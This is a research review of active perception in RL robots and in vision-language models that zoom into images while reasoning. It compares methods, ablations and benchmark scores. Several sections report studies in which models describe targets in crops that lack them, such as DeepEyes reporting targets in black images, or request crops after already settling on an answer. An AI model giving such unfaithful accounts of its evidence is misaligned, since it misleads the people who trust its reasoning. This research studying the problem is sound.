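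### Two heads and a summed value

Shang and Ryoo call their agent SUGARL, short for Sensorimotor Understanding Guided Active Reinforcement Learning. In Atari games, it receives only a square window of each frame. At every step it chooses a joystick action and one of 16 window positions in a 4-by-4 grid.

A single policy for both choices would have to score every combination. With 18 joystick actions and 16 windows, that makes 288 values. SUGARL has one convolutional network with two output heads, a motor head with 18 values and a sensory head with 16, and it treats the value of a combination as the sum of the two:

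Q(motor, sensory) = Q_m(motor) + Q_s(sensory)

The agent takes the action that each head values most, and training adjusts both heads to move the sum of their values towards one target, as in DQN. Suppose the motor head estimates a value of 2.0 for moving left and the sensory head estimates 0.5 for the top-left window, for a total of 2.5. The agent receives a reward of 1, and the best values at the next step are 1.5 and 0.6. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 2.1 = 3.08. The total is below the target, so training raises both estimates.

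Because SUGARL adds separate values for moving and looking, it cannot match its window to the joystick action it chooses at the same step. Suppose looking left after moving left and looking right after moving right are each worth 1, and the other two combinations are worth 0. No separate values for the moves and the looks add up to these four numbers, and the closest fit gives 0.5 to every combination.

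### A penalty for not seeing one's own action

The added reward comes from a second network, which Shang and Ryoo train on the same experience. It receives two consecutive observations and predicts which motor action the agent took between them. If p is the probability that this network gives to the true action, the agent receives

r = r_game − β · (1 − p)

If the window shows the player's character moving left, the network may give 0.9 to "left", so the penalty is 0.1β. If the window shows an empty corner, the network has to guess and p may be 0.1, so the penalty is 0.9β. Both heads learn from the combined reward. Shang and Ryoo report that a sensory head trained on the penalty alone usually fails to learn.

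The factor β scales the penalty in each game. It equals a reference agent's average reward per step, which Shang and Ryoo took from agents trained on the full screen or from the highest return possible in an episode. If the reference agent earns 400 points in 1,000 steps, β is 0.4. An agent that never sees any trace of its actions would then lose 400 points over 1,000 steps, as much as the reference agent earns.

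This penalty favours views that contain the agent's own body. In Breakout, the agent can tell whether it moved left or right from a window on the paddle, but not from one on the ball. The agent that played Catch in 2014 followed the ball, although it was rewarded only for the final catch. SUGARL still earns points for returning the ball, so it also has a reason to look at the ball, but it receives a small penalty whenever the paddle is out of view.

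Some actions have no visible effect, such as pushing the paddle against a wall it already touches, and the agent is then penalized wherever it places its window. Because the motor head learns from the same reward, it has a slight incentive to choose actions with visible effects, whether or not they help in the game.

### Stitching recent views together

SUGARL also has a short memory, which Shang and Ryoo call persistence-of-vision memory. It pastes the last few windows into one image, each at the location the agent chose to look at. Three non-overlapping windows of 20 by 20 pixels cover 17% of an 84-by-84 screen, compared with 6% for one. The older windows may be out of date, so a moving ball can appear in two places in the combined image.

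A second version passes each window through the network and combines the results in an LSTM, which also works for three-dimensional scenes. On Atari, plain pasting did better, scoring 0.810 with the largest window against 0.470 for the LSTM version, both relative to the full-view DQN after 1 million steps. This is not surprising, since pasting preserves the position of everything the agent saw, while the LSTM has to learn it.

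### Scores relative to the full screen

Shang and Ryoo trained agents on 26 games for 1 million steps, with five runs each. They report the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, so a few extreme games cannot dominate it. The windows are 20, 30 and 50 pixels wide and cover 6%, 13% and 35% of the screen.

| Agent | 20 pixels | 30 pixels | 50 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUGARL, 1 million steps | 0.475 | 0.810 | 0.805 |
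| One joint policy, 1 million steps | 0.132 | 0.222 | 0.171 |
| SUGARL, 5 million steps | 1.170 | 1.121 | 1.553 |
| One joint policy, 5 million steps | 0.332 | 0.640 | 1.145 |

After 1 million steps, SUGARL scored 3.6 to 4.7 times as high as a single policy that chose among all combinations of looking and acting and learned from the game reward alone. The lead shrank with more training, to a factor of 1.4 for the largest window. Part of SUGARL's advantage is therefore that it learns faster, since the single policy has eight times as many combinations to try.

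SUGARL compares less well with the full-screen DQN, which scored 4.106 after 5 million steps. At that point, SUGARL's best score was 38% of the DQN's, and its score with the smallest window was 28%. The full-view score of 1.0 after 1 million steps was a low baseline, since a DQN has barely started learning by then.

Shang and Ryoo also gave the agent a blurred periphery, a copy of the rest of the screen shrunk to 20 by 20 pixels. With it, SUGARL scored 0.01 above the full-view DQN after 1 million steps. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, take this as evidence that selective looking can help even when the agent isn't forced to do it. That evidence is thin, because Shang and Ryoo give an uncertainty of 0.2 for the difference. With the 50-pixel window, SUGARL beat the full view on 13 of 26 games, which is consistent with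 a tie.

Comparisons with simpler ways of looking support the claim that the sensory policy learned something useful. Shang and Ryoo compared SUGARL with agents whose window jumped at random, swept the screen from left to right and top to bottom, or stayed in one place. SUGARL beat all of them at every window size. With the 50-pixel window, though, a window fixed at the centre or the bottom right came close, because most of the action in these games happens there. On six simulated control tasks, such as making a cheetah run, SUGARL beat the regular sweep by 13% to 27%.

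Letting the agent move its window only to a neighbouring position also raised the score from 0.805 to 0.945 with the large window. With the smallest window it lowered the score from 0.475 to 0.367, probably because a small window that moves so slowly reaches the relevant part of the screen too late.

### How much of the gain comes from the penalty

The ablations, which remove or add one part at a time, use the 50-pixel window without the periphery.

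| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| No penalty, no memory | 0.231 |
| Random windows | 0.367 |
| No penalty, with memory | 0.421 |
| Unscaled penalty, with memory | 0.423 |
| Scaled penalty, with memory (full SUGARL) | 0.805 |

The third and fourth rows are almost identical, so the penalty by itself added almost nothing. Nearly all of the gain appeared when Shang and Ryoo multiplied the penalty by β, which they take from an agent that sees the full screen or from knowledge of the highest possible return. If an agent's view is limited by its hardware, there is no full-view version to supply β, and its designers would have to estimate or tune it. The published scores therefore show how well the penalty works when the achievable return is already known.

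Rewarding the agent for informative views, instead of penalising it for uninformative ones, also worked worse. In versions without the memory, the agent scored 0.322 with the reward and 0.360 with the penalty. Shang and Ryoo explain that rewards for clear views can lift the total above the best return the game itself allows, which a penalty never can. An agent might then collect these rewards by staying alive and watching itself.

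The ablations don't settle whether the game's reward alone can teach an agent where to look. In the table, the learned policy without the penalty scored 0.421, barely above the 0.367 for random windows. But Shang and Ryoo repeated the experiment with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that also rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. With SAC, the policy without the penalty scored 0.504, and random looking scored 0.134. Adding the penalty raised the score to 0.785, so it helped with both algorithms.

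SAC needed a small fixed entropy bonus, which rewards varied actions. When it tuned the bonus automatically, its sensory policies scored 0.444 with the largest window, compared with 0.785 for the fixed bonus. The agent seems to look better when it can settle on a place.

### A camera that moves around a robot arm

Shang and Ryoo also tried SUGARL on five simulated robot tasks. The agent controls an arm and, separately, a free-floating camera, which it can shift slightly and turn by up to 5 degrees at each step. They compared SUGARL with cameras in hand-picked positions, including one mounted on the robot's hand. The numbers are raw task rewards over 30 test runs, so they are comparable only within a row.

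| Task | SUGARL, best memory | Camera on the hand | Best fixed camera | One joint policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe a table | 74.1 | 16.1 | 49.4 | 12.4 |
| Open a door | 291.0 | 114.6 | 240.6 | 22.8 |
| Fit a nut onto a peg | 108.6 | 102.9 | 49.9 | 8.4 |
| Lift a block | 88.8 | 233.9 | 122.6 | 10.7 |
| Stack blocks | 32.4 | 73.0 | 14.7 | 0.5 |

SUGARL clearly won on the table and door tasks. On the two block tasks, the hand-mounted camera scored more than twice as high as SUGARL, and a fixed camera also beat SUGARL on lifting. The nut task is close to a draw, because the SUGARL column shows the best of three memory designs for each task, and the other two scored 65.2 and 78.0 there.

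A camera on the hand approaches the block whenever the hand does, so the agent gets a close view without learning where to look. This is probably why a hand camera is so hard to beat when the task is to pick up something small. It also breaks SUGARL's assumption that sensory and motor actions are independent. Shang and Ryoo acknowledge this and add that moving a sensor at every step may be impractical where each movement takes time, as in remote control.

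### EyeRobot: looking that helps predict a person's movement

Physical robots cannot practise for millions of steps with a moving camera. In *Eye, Robot*, Kerr, Hari and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training on recordings. A person steered a robot arm through each task by remote control while a 360-degree camera recorded the robot's surroundings. Software can cut out the view that an eye pointing in any direction would have had, so the sensory policy can try many ways of looking from one demonstration. On the finished robot, an ordinary camera on two fast motors at the base of the arm replaces the 360-degree one.

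EyeRobot trains two policies together. The hand policy learns by imitation to predict the gripper's path over the next second from the current view and the arm's joint positions. The eye policy learns by reinforcement learning to move the eye in one of eight directions or keep it still. Its reward is the negative Fréchet distance between the predicted path and the path in the demonstration. This distance is roughly the length of the shortest leash that lets a person walk one path while a dog walks the other. If the eye looks at the towel that the person in the demonstration was about to grasp, the hand policy can predict the grasp, and the eye policy gets a higher reward.

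The eye policy learns where to look without being told, but it and the hand policy depend on each other in the circular way that Whitehead and Ballard described. At first, the hand learns from views selected by an untrained eye, and the eye's reward comes from an untrained hand. Kerr and colleagues set the eye's learning rate to half the hand's and froze the first 30 frames of each recording so the eye could search before the arm moved. They also pretrained the eye to centre named objects in its view.

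EyeRobot was tested on tasks with objects spread over a 210-degree arc around the arm. On two of these tasks, it was compared with ordinary camera positions, with every system trained on the same demonstrations.

| Task | EyeRobot | Wrist camera | External camera | Wrist and external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an eraser on a shelf | 60% | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Same, with the shelf moved after the grasp | 100% | 10% | not reported | 40% |
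| Hover over a button, slow moves (error) | 4.0 cm | 5.3 cm | 7.8 cm | 7.1 cm |
| Hover over a button, fast moves (error) | 4.7 cm | 4.7 cm | 9.9 cm | 5.5 cm |

The first row repeats what Shang and Ryoo found in simulation. As long as the wrist camera can see the eraser, it is the best place for a camera. It failed when an experimenter moved the shelf, because the robot could not look for the shelf without moving its hand. (EyeRobot's own rise from 60% to 100% does not mean that moving the shelf made the task easier. In those trials the eraser always started in the same place, and most of EyeRobot's failures in the first row were narrowly missed grasps.)

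In the hardest task, the robot puts a towel into a bucket, and in some trials neither is in view at the start. EyeRobot succeeded in 60% of those trials whether or not it had the earlier training on named objects, so the reward for predicting movement was enough to make it search. Over all starting positions, it succeeded in about 72% of trials with that training and 62% without, a difference well within the stated uncertainty.

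The eye swept back and forth to search, moved from the towel to the bucket once the gripper held the towel, and followed the shelf while the hand was elsewhere. A version with uniform resolution kept the target only loosely in view, and its average error on the button task was 6.4 cm, compared with 4.4 cm for the version with a sharp centre. An experimenter could make the uniform version lose the button entirely by slowly moving a yellow cup.

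The robot sometimes looked left, found no towel, and then grasped at an average spot on the right without looking there. The first look showed that the towel was probably on the right, but the hand needed its exact position, which only a second look would supply. Kerr and colleagues trace this "blind grasping" to the demonstrations, which contain few towels near the edges of the workspace. An average guess is then close enough to the recorded movement to give the eye a decent reward, even though a real grasp there can miss the towel.

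The recording also doesn't show the consequences of a bad look, because in training the recorded arm completes the task wherever the eye points. On the real robot, the arm follows the hand policy's predictions, so looking in the wrong direction can lead to a missed grasp.

### EyeRobot 2.0: choosing from a list of objects

*EyeRobot 2.0* (Hari, Kerr and colleagues, 2026) aimed at finer work with two arms, such as capping a marker or pushing a straw through the lid of a cup. It replaces the first EyeRobot's moving camera with a fixed stereo pair that captures the whole table. Software re-renders the two images as if a pair of eyes had turned towards one point, and the networks receive crops at several scales around that point, sharp at the centre. EyeRobot 2.0 therefore selects from what the camera has already captured, as AdaptiveNN and CanViT do with photographs, while the first EyeRobot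 physically turns away from part of the scene.

Two policies control where the robot looks. A fixation policy learns to point the simulated eyes at a named object, and its reward is minus the distance from the fixation point to the object's centre, as estimated by separate vision models. After that, a small network called the target selector picks an object about twice a second from a list made for the task. Like the eye in the first EyeRobot, it is rewarded according to how well the hand policy predicts the demonstrated movement. The hand policy expresses its movements relative to the fixation point, so "forward" means towards whatever the robot is looking at.

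Hari and colleagues ran more than 1,000 trials on seven real tasks, with 10 to 53 minutes of demonstrations per task. EyeRobot 2.0 succeeded in about 67% of trials without wrist cameras. Policies with the same stereo camera but no gaze succeeded in 27%, and policies with one overhead view and two wrist cameras in 52%. Where the wrist cameras had a clear view, the success rates were close, at 69% for EyeRobot 2.0 and 64% for the wrist-camera policies. Where the held object blocked the wrist cameras, EyeRobot 2.0 succeeded in 48% of trials and the wrist-camera policies in 22%. On the marker task, EyeRobot 2.0 succeeded 17 times, and the policy without gaze succeeded once in 25 attempts.

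These gains do not all come from choosing where to look. In simulation, Hari and colleagues compared the full system with versions that each lacked one part.

| Version | Success in simulation |
|---|---|
| Full system | 74% |
| Gaze fixed on the best single object | 69% |
| Movements not expressed relative to the gaze | 53% |
| Gaze fixed on the worst single object | 50% |

Looking at a sensible object matters a great deal, but learning when to switch between objects adds only 5 points over always looking at the best one. Most simulated tasks have one or two stages, while some of the real ones have six, so switching may help more on the real robot, though nobody has tested this. Expressing movements relative to the gaze adds 21 points, which suggests that a steady reference point helps the hand policy at least as much as a sharper picture.

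During part of the marker task, the target selector has the robot look at the pencil pouch while its hands are busy with something else. Hari and colleagues suggest that the robot uses the pouch as an anchor, because the pouch always stood roughly straight ahead in the demonstrations. Someone watching could easily misread the robot's gaze as a sign of planning ahead.

The selector also receives only the positions of the arms, not images. It can learn that the straw comes after the cup, but it cannot choose a second target based on what the first look revealed. In the earlier example with two doors, that ability made a second look worthwhile. EyeRobot 2.0 has learned a routine for looking, timed by the movement of its arms, and it uses the image only to find each object on the list.

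Hari and colleagues scattered colourful objects over the table to test whether gaze protects a robot against distraction. EyeRobot 2.0 completed the first grasp in 56 of 75 trials, compared with 35 for the policy with wrist cameras and 12 for the one without gaze. It completed the full task in 17 trials, compared with 8 and 0. The distractors still reduced its success rate sharply, from 76–94% on the same three tasks without them to 16–32%.

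### Training with sensors that the robot will not have

In *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a wrist camera, the arrangement that was so hard to beat, for a task it suits badly, finding a toy hidden among shelves and drawers. The robot has to move its arm to look around, so looking and acting are separated in time. A search policy moves the arm until an object detector has found the toy in two consecutive checks, and then π0, a general-purpose vision-language-action model, takes over and grasps it.

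The search policy learns from recorded demonstrations by weighted imitation. It copies every recorded action, but copies the good ones more, with a weight of

exp(A / λ)

where A, the advantage, is how much better the action was than the policy's usual behaviour in that situation, and λ sets how strongly the weights differ. If λ is 0.5, an action with an advantage of 1 gets a weight of 7.4 and an action with an advantage of −1 gets 0.14, so the policy copies the first about 55 times as strongly.

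Hu and colleagues estimate the advantage with privileged information, which is available only during training. The networks that evaluate actions receive an outline of the toy in the camera image, while the policy gets only the wrist image, the last six hand positions and a rough map of where the camera has already pointed. Without privileged information, the evaluating networks would be subject to perceptual aliasing, because the toy can be hidden in different places when the views look alike. Hu and colleagues prove that the usual learning rule can then converge to wrong values.

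Privileged information can also do harm if it lets the policy's teacher act without looking. In a simulated test, Hu and colleagues trained an expert that knew where the object was, then had a second policy imitate it from camera images alone. The expert went straight to the object. Its imitator learned to head for the middle of the workspace and stopped improving at 80% success. The policy trained with weighted imitation learned to scan the workspace first and reached 100%.

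On the real robot, Hu and colleagues compared the search policy with a hand-written routine that visits every hiding place in a fixed order. The search score is split equally between getting the toy into view, approaching it and keeping it in view.

| Search area | Search score, learned | Search score, routine | Toy grasped, learned | Toy grasped, routine | Steps, learned | Steps, routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
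| Bookshelf, toy pineapple | 92% | 64% | 44% | 44% | 37 | 105 |
| Bookshelf, toy duck | 81% | 96% | 44% | 22% | 27 | 107 |
| Bookshelf and cabinet | 78% | 53% | 40% | 45% | 46 | 183 |
| Bookshelf, cabinet and low shelf | 73% | 78% | 50% | 30% | 43 | 297 |

The learned policy does not beat the routine on every measure, although Hu and colleagues write that their method consistently outperforms the baselines. The routine found the duck more reliably and scored higher on the most cluttered scene, and the differences in grasping are mostly within the uncertainty of 10 to 17 points. The learned policy's clear advantage is speed, since it needed between a third and a seventh as many steps. A routine that checks everything is slow but reliable, and beating it on speed is a fair test of whether an agent has learned where to look first.

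The comparison without privileged information is clearer. The same method with ordinary judging networks led to a grasp in 0%, 17%, 10% and 40% of trials. Plain imitation of the successful demonstrations reached 15% to 20%, and π0 alone reached 10% to 33%. All the search policies learned only from recordings, without practising on the robot, so good demonstrations mattered. In the most cluttered scene, the search score was 55% with 195 mixed demonstrations from four people and 73% with 50 demonstrations from one expert.

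### What the reward already decides

An agent's choice of view has real consequences, as EyeRobot's blind grasps show. But an agent trained with an added reward may look somewhere because doing so helps with the task or because it increases that reward, and the camera's path is the same in both cases.

Hu and colleagues give their reward in full, which makes the problem easy to see. At each step the agent earns up to 0.5 for having the toy near a target spot in the image, up to 0.3 for having it appear large, and 10 for having it overlap the target region. That region is at the top centre because the gripper covers the lower half of the image and π0 grasps best when the toy appears there. So when the robot approaches the toy and holds it in the upper part of its view, this shows only that the agent does what it was rewarded for. The search score measures nearly the same behaviour. The grasping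 rate is better evidence because it measures whether π0 grasps the toy, which the agent isn't directly rewarded for.

The same doubt applies to SUGARL. Shang and Ryoo map where the window spent its time. In Battle Zone it stayed on the gun sight and the area where enemies appear, and in Boxing and Freeway it roughly followed the player's character or another object of interest. They compare this with the way people track moving things, but the penalty for hidden actions also encourages the window to follow the player's character. They measured how far the choice of windows departs from an even spread over all 16 positions, and every policy had clear preferences. A window that never moved would depart the most, so this measure can't distinguish tracking from a fixed habit.

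Other rewards encourage different ways of looking. *Reinforcement Learning for Active Perception in Autonomous Navigation* (2026) describes a robot that steers its body and camera together. It earns extra reward for turning the camera to regions it has not yet seen and is penalized for jerky movement. Hu and colleagues object to rewards for new information in general, because seeing the back of a shelf earns as much as seeing inside a drawer where a toy might be. Li and colleagues note in their survey that a policy may exploit features of the reward that exist only in its training environment.

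Designers can train an agent where to look by having it copy people instead of rewarding it for looking. *EgoReveal* (2026) trains a camera arm to reproduce the head movements of people wearing smart glasses. In *Act, Sense, Act*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2026) pretrained a humanoid robot on 22 hours of first-person recordings of people doing tasks such as cooking and repairing bicycles. The robot succeeded 83% of the time on five search tasks, but only 41% when they removed its memory of the past five seconds. When collecting the robot's own demonstrations, they kept the operators from seeing the scene until each recording began, so the demonstrations show operators actually searching through the robot's camera.

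The same study describes how watching a robot look around can mislead, a problem the researchers call illusory exploration. One baseline found a hidden croissant in under two minutes on average by turning its head at random, and often could not hold still once it came into view. Two others nearly always turned their heads the same way and succeeded when the target happened to be there. To check their own robot, the researchers took the croissant away during a ten-minute run. The robot went back to scanning, fixed its gaze on the croissant when it reappeared, and resumed scanning when it vanished again. Kerr and colleagues ran the same kind of test by moving the shelf after the grasp, and the eye followed the shelf.

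Tests of this kind show that the gaze responds to the scene, but not that the agent looks because it lacks information. Meinert and colleagues point out that an agent may move around an obstacle to see behind it, to get past it, or both, and that its actions alone cannot distinguish these purposes. The purposes are hardest to separate in Hu and colleagues' robot, whose arm brings both the camera and the gripper closer to the toy in a single movement.

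## Vision-language models that choose where to zoom

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. It can change its view of a stored photograph by requesting an enlarged crop, whereas a robot has to move its camera. Since 2025, companies and research groups have trained general-purpose models to request crops while they reason. These crops resemble the glimpses of the 2014 recurrent attention model, but the newer models usually receive the whole image first, so a correct answer may not depend on the crop.

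### Reasoning, cropping and reasoning again

OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) introduced o3 and o4-mini, two models that crop, enlarge and rotate images while reasoning. In one example, a user asks o3 what is written on a notebook page in a photograph. The model finds that the text is upside down, rotates the image, crops the lower part and reads a note about finishing a roadmap.

In each round, the model writes some reasoning about the question and the image, then either an answer or a request that names a tool and gives the coordinates of a rectangle. If it writes a request, ordinary software cuts that rectangle out of the stored image, enlarges it and adds it to the model's input, and the model continues writing. The prompt in *From Illusion to Intention* (2025) forbids the model to request a crop and answer in the same round, so it must receive the crop before answering.

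OpenAI has not published the details of o3's training. *DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) openly describes a similar system, which is therefore easier to compare with the 2014 model.

| | 2014 model | DeepEyes |
|---|---|---|
| First input | One glimpse | The whole image, shrunk if it is very large |
| Memory | 256 numbers, rewritten at every step | All earlier text and images |
| Choice of place | A point drawn from a normal distribution | The corners of a rectangle, written as text |
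| End of looking | After a fixed number of glimpses | When the model answers, after at most six rounds of zooming |
| Reward | Correct label | Correct answer, correct format, and a bonus for zooming |

DeepEyes can also choose how much to enlarge by setting the size of the rectangle. The difference in the first row matters most for interpretation, because DeepEyes keeps the whole image in its input and can answer from that.

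### How DeepEyes learned to zoom

Zheng and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and gave it no worked examples of zooming. They trained it with GRPO, a relative of REINFORCE in which the model attempts each question several times, here 16. The average reward of the 16 attempts replaces the learned baseline in the 2014 model, so training makes the text of better-than-average attempts more likely and that of the others less likely. The text includes the coordinates of every crop, so useful and useless looks in the same attempt get equal credit, as in the 2014 model.

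At first the model rarely zoomed and often picked poor regions. Zheng and colleagues therefore removed questions that the untrained model always or never answered correctly. For questions about fine detail, they kept only those the model could solve when given the right crop. They also gave the model a bonus for zooming, but only if its answer was correct.

They tested the model on V*, which has 191 questions about small objects in large photographs, and on HR-Bench, which uses images about 4,000 and 8,000 pixels wide. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

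| Version | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.2 | 68.8 | 65.3 |
| Trained to reason in text only | 88.5 | 75.4 | 60.8 |
| Trained with the zoom tool, no bonus | 87.4 | 53.4 | 55.4 |
| Trained with a bonus for any zooming | 87.4 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| DeepEyes | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 |

Without the bonus, the model soon stopped zooming. The most informative comparison is with the text-only version, which gained 17.3 points on V* without any crops. DeepEyes gained 18.9, a difference of about three questions. The text-only version also matched DeepEyes on the 4K images. DeepEyes was clearly ahead only on the 8K images, where text-only training made the model worse than it was before.

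Image size may explain this. According to a later replication, the official test settings let the model receive about 12.8 million pixels in its first view. A typical V* photograph fits within that limit at full resolution, but an 8K frame has about 33 million pixels, so a crop from it can show detail missing from the first view.

OpenAI reported that o3 scored 95.7% on V* but gave no score for o3 without zooming. *InSight-o3* (2025) trains a search model to find the relevant region for a separate reasoning model. Adding the search model raised GPT-5-mini's score from 39.0% to 61.5% on a benchmark of maps and charts, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 80.1% to 87.6% on V*.

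### Swapping the crop for a random one

In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran six open models on V* under three conditions to test whether they need their crops. The models could zoom normally, had to answer without zooming, or received a random part of the image whenever they requested a crop.

| Model | Zooming | No zooming | Random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
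| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Thyme | 83.2% | 80.2% | 82.2% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 84.8% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.4% | 82.0% | 38.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8% | 82.3% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1% | 84.2% | 30.4% |

The contents of DeepEyes's crops had no measurable effect on its accuracy on this benchmark. The last three models evidently do use their crops, but the collapse in their accuracy exaggerates how much they need them, since all three score above 80% with no crops. When a crop did not show what they had requested, they often requested another, and in 50% to 85% of runs they reached the limit on requests. When Wang and colleagues made them answer at that point, accuracy partly recovered but stayed well below normal.

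Wang and colleagues also swapped one crop at a time, keeping everything the model had written before it. They measured the probability of the correct option minus that of the most probable wrong one. In DeepEyes, a real crop raised this gap by 0.41 on average and a random crop by 0.36, so most of the change came from requesting a crop, regardless of what it showed. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a real crop raised the gap by 0.20 and a random one by almost nothing.

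A crop's value also depended on what the model already had. In 64% of Qwen3-VL-8B's requests, the gap was above 0.95 before the crop arrived, and those crops contributed nothing. The others contributed 0.55 on average. This fits the two-door example, where looking has no value once no result could change the choice. The model has learned how to look, but it often looks when it doesn't need to. Only 21% of its runs contained an informative crop and stopped in good time, and these runs account for the whole gain from zooming on V*. Such runs made up 45% of the total for Mini-o3 and 8% for DeepEyes.

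Zooming helped more on VisualProbe, a harder search benchmark, where it raised Mini-o3's score from 33.7% to 55.0% and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 36.9% to 48.6%. On a benchmark of everyday scenes, it lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 3.7 points. Wang and colleagues could not test closed models such as o3 because outsiders cannot replace their crops.

### Crops that never arrive

Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, removed the crops during training as well. Their model learned to write ordinary crop requests, but each one returned only a note that the image output had been skipped. After training on 65,000 examples, it averaged 1.4 points higher across six benchmarks than a model that received real crops. They conclude that the gains attributed to the image come from the written request, which specifies where to look and what to look for.

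Their results support the claim that the returned crops were unnecessary, but not the claim that the written requests produced a gain. The original model, answering directly with no tools and no extra training, averaged 73.9% on the same six benchmarks. The version without crops averaged 71.2%, and the one with crops 69.8%. Any benefit from writing the request was too small to offset the drop in score from this training.

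Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, studied Thyme and DeepEyesV2, which write small programs to manipulate images. Asked to name the material of a glove, one model wrote a program that only displayed the original photograph again. Of the problems that the models solved with tools, 96% for Thyme and 93% for DeepEyesV2 were also solved by at least one of two tool-free models, so the tool-free side had two chances at each problem.

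A medical study reports the opposite effect. *Learning to Seek Evidence* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent to decide when to consult an image-analysis tool about a chest X-ray. Hiding the region the agent relied on worsened its Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, by 0.029. However, the tool picks the region, so the agent chooses only whether to look. The agent's best Brier score in the main experiment was 0.403, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering "50%" every time.

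### Why a good crop helps but training neglects it

Zooming can still help. In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) gave three models the correct crop instead of letting them choose one. On V*, the crop raised the two Qwen models' accuracy by 11 to 15 points, even when they had received the image at full resolution. Enlarging the crop spreads the same pixels over more of the model's input vectors, which makes small details easier to use.

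Ge and colleagues then shrank the first view to a seventeenth of the original pixels and collected the questions that the model got wrong from this view but right with a sharp crop. Enlarging the blurred pixels the model already had corrected 47% to 73% of these answers, depending on the model and benchmark, while enlarging a random region corrected 1% to 3%. The model needed new pixels in 23% to 50% of cases, or 12% to 23% when the first view kept a quarter of the original pixels. Zooming therefore often helps more by giving weight to information the model already has than by supplying new detail.

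Reinforcement learning seems to do little to teach models to exploit this. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, tested two models throughout training, with and without the zoom tool. More than 70% of the change in accuracy also appeared without the tool, and training without any tool led to almost the same tool-free accuracy as training with it. In using the tool, the models mainly learned to make fewer of the mistakes it caused.

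Ma and colleagues also examined 370 questions that one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL, still got wrong at the end. It had not zoomed on 271 of them, and in a sample of 100 of these, the researchers judged that it should have zoomed on 82. On the 99 questions where it had zoomed, it chose the wrong region 52 times. On another 37, the crop showed the answer clearly and the model still got it wrong.

The reward may explain this. A model that can answer a training question from the whole image earns the same reward whether or not it uses the crop. Wang and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis, and Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a training method on it in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*. At each stage, they keep only the questions that the current model gets right more often when given the correct crop. They also reward it for answering directly when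 it can. Their model, FaithTWI, scored 77.3% on the 8K images with zooming and 71.5% without. A version trained on the same kind of questions without the zoom tool scored 70.6%, so zooming helped in this case.

### What the model writes about its crops

The written reasoning seems to show why the model looked and what it found, which the glimpse paths of 2014 could not. Zhao and colleagues tested this reasoning on V* by replacing the first crop with one that certainly showed the target, one that certainly did not, or a black image. The table shows how often the model's next lines were wrong.

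| Model | Denied a visible target | Reported a target in a random crop without one | Reported a target in a black image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% | 98.0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% | 95.1% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| FaithTWI | 8.7% | 2.2% | 0.0% |

DeepEyes reported that the target was present almost regardless of what the crop contained, so its reports are not evidence of the crop's contents. It may have found the target in the whole image, which was still in its input, and described it as though it were in the crop. CodeV's training rewarded it for cropping the right region, but it usually denied that the target was there, so such a reward evidently does not teach a model to report what is in the region. In one example, CodeV zoomed several more times after the denial and then answered correctly.

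When Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training, the model's accuracy on V* without zooming rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, but its false reports of a target also rose, from 51.7% to 100%.

The FaithTWI paper attributes the method's better record to the choice of training questions, but its ablations suggest that an initial round of 1,000 worked examples mattered more. The model judged 94.5% of crops correctly with the full method, 91.9% without the selection of questions and the reward for direct answers, and only 51.9% without the worked examples. Some of those examples show a model noticing that its crop missed the target and trying again, so they teach accurate reporting directly. *ZoomLynx* (2026) also begins with worked examples, including some that a model should answer without zooming.

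The reasons a model gives before requesting a crop can also mislead. In the runs that Wang and colleagues classed as calling without looking, the model had already settled on its final answer in the text before the request about 58% of the time, compared with 28% in the runs that used their crops well. A reader would take such a crop for a check, although it was unlikely to change the answer.

The crop itself is a more reliable record, because people can compare it with what the model wrote. But as with attention maps, only an intervention can show whether the answer depended on the crop.

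### An exam that one look cannot pass

If models can answer many benchmark questions from the first view, a better test needs questions they cannot answer that way. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) designed 17 such tasks, with five images each, in *An Exam for Active Observers*. Some require counting scattered things, such as separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph. Others require following a tangled rope or a path through a maze, or comparing shapes that are far apart in the image.

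A program generates the exact layout of each image, and an image model turns it into a realistic picture. The images are hard to summarise in words. Twenty scattered dots have 190 pairwise relations, and a model that describes the scene once and then reasons from its description loses most of them.

| Participant | Reasoning only | Writing and running its own code |
|---|---|---|
| Three people, average | 96.1% | not applicable |
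| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.2% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.9% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.7% | not tested |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% |

These scores are from July 2026, and newer models may do better. With 85 questions, one answer is worth 1.2 points, so the order of the models in the middle column means little, but the gap between the models and humans is far too large for that to matter. More reasoning barely helped. GPT-5.5 scored 2.4% at its lowest reasoning setting and 10.6% at its highest, which cost almost a hundred times as much per question.

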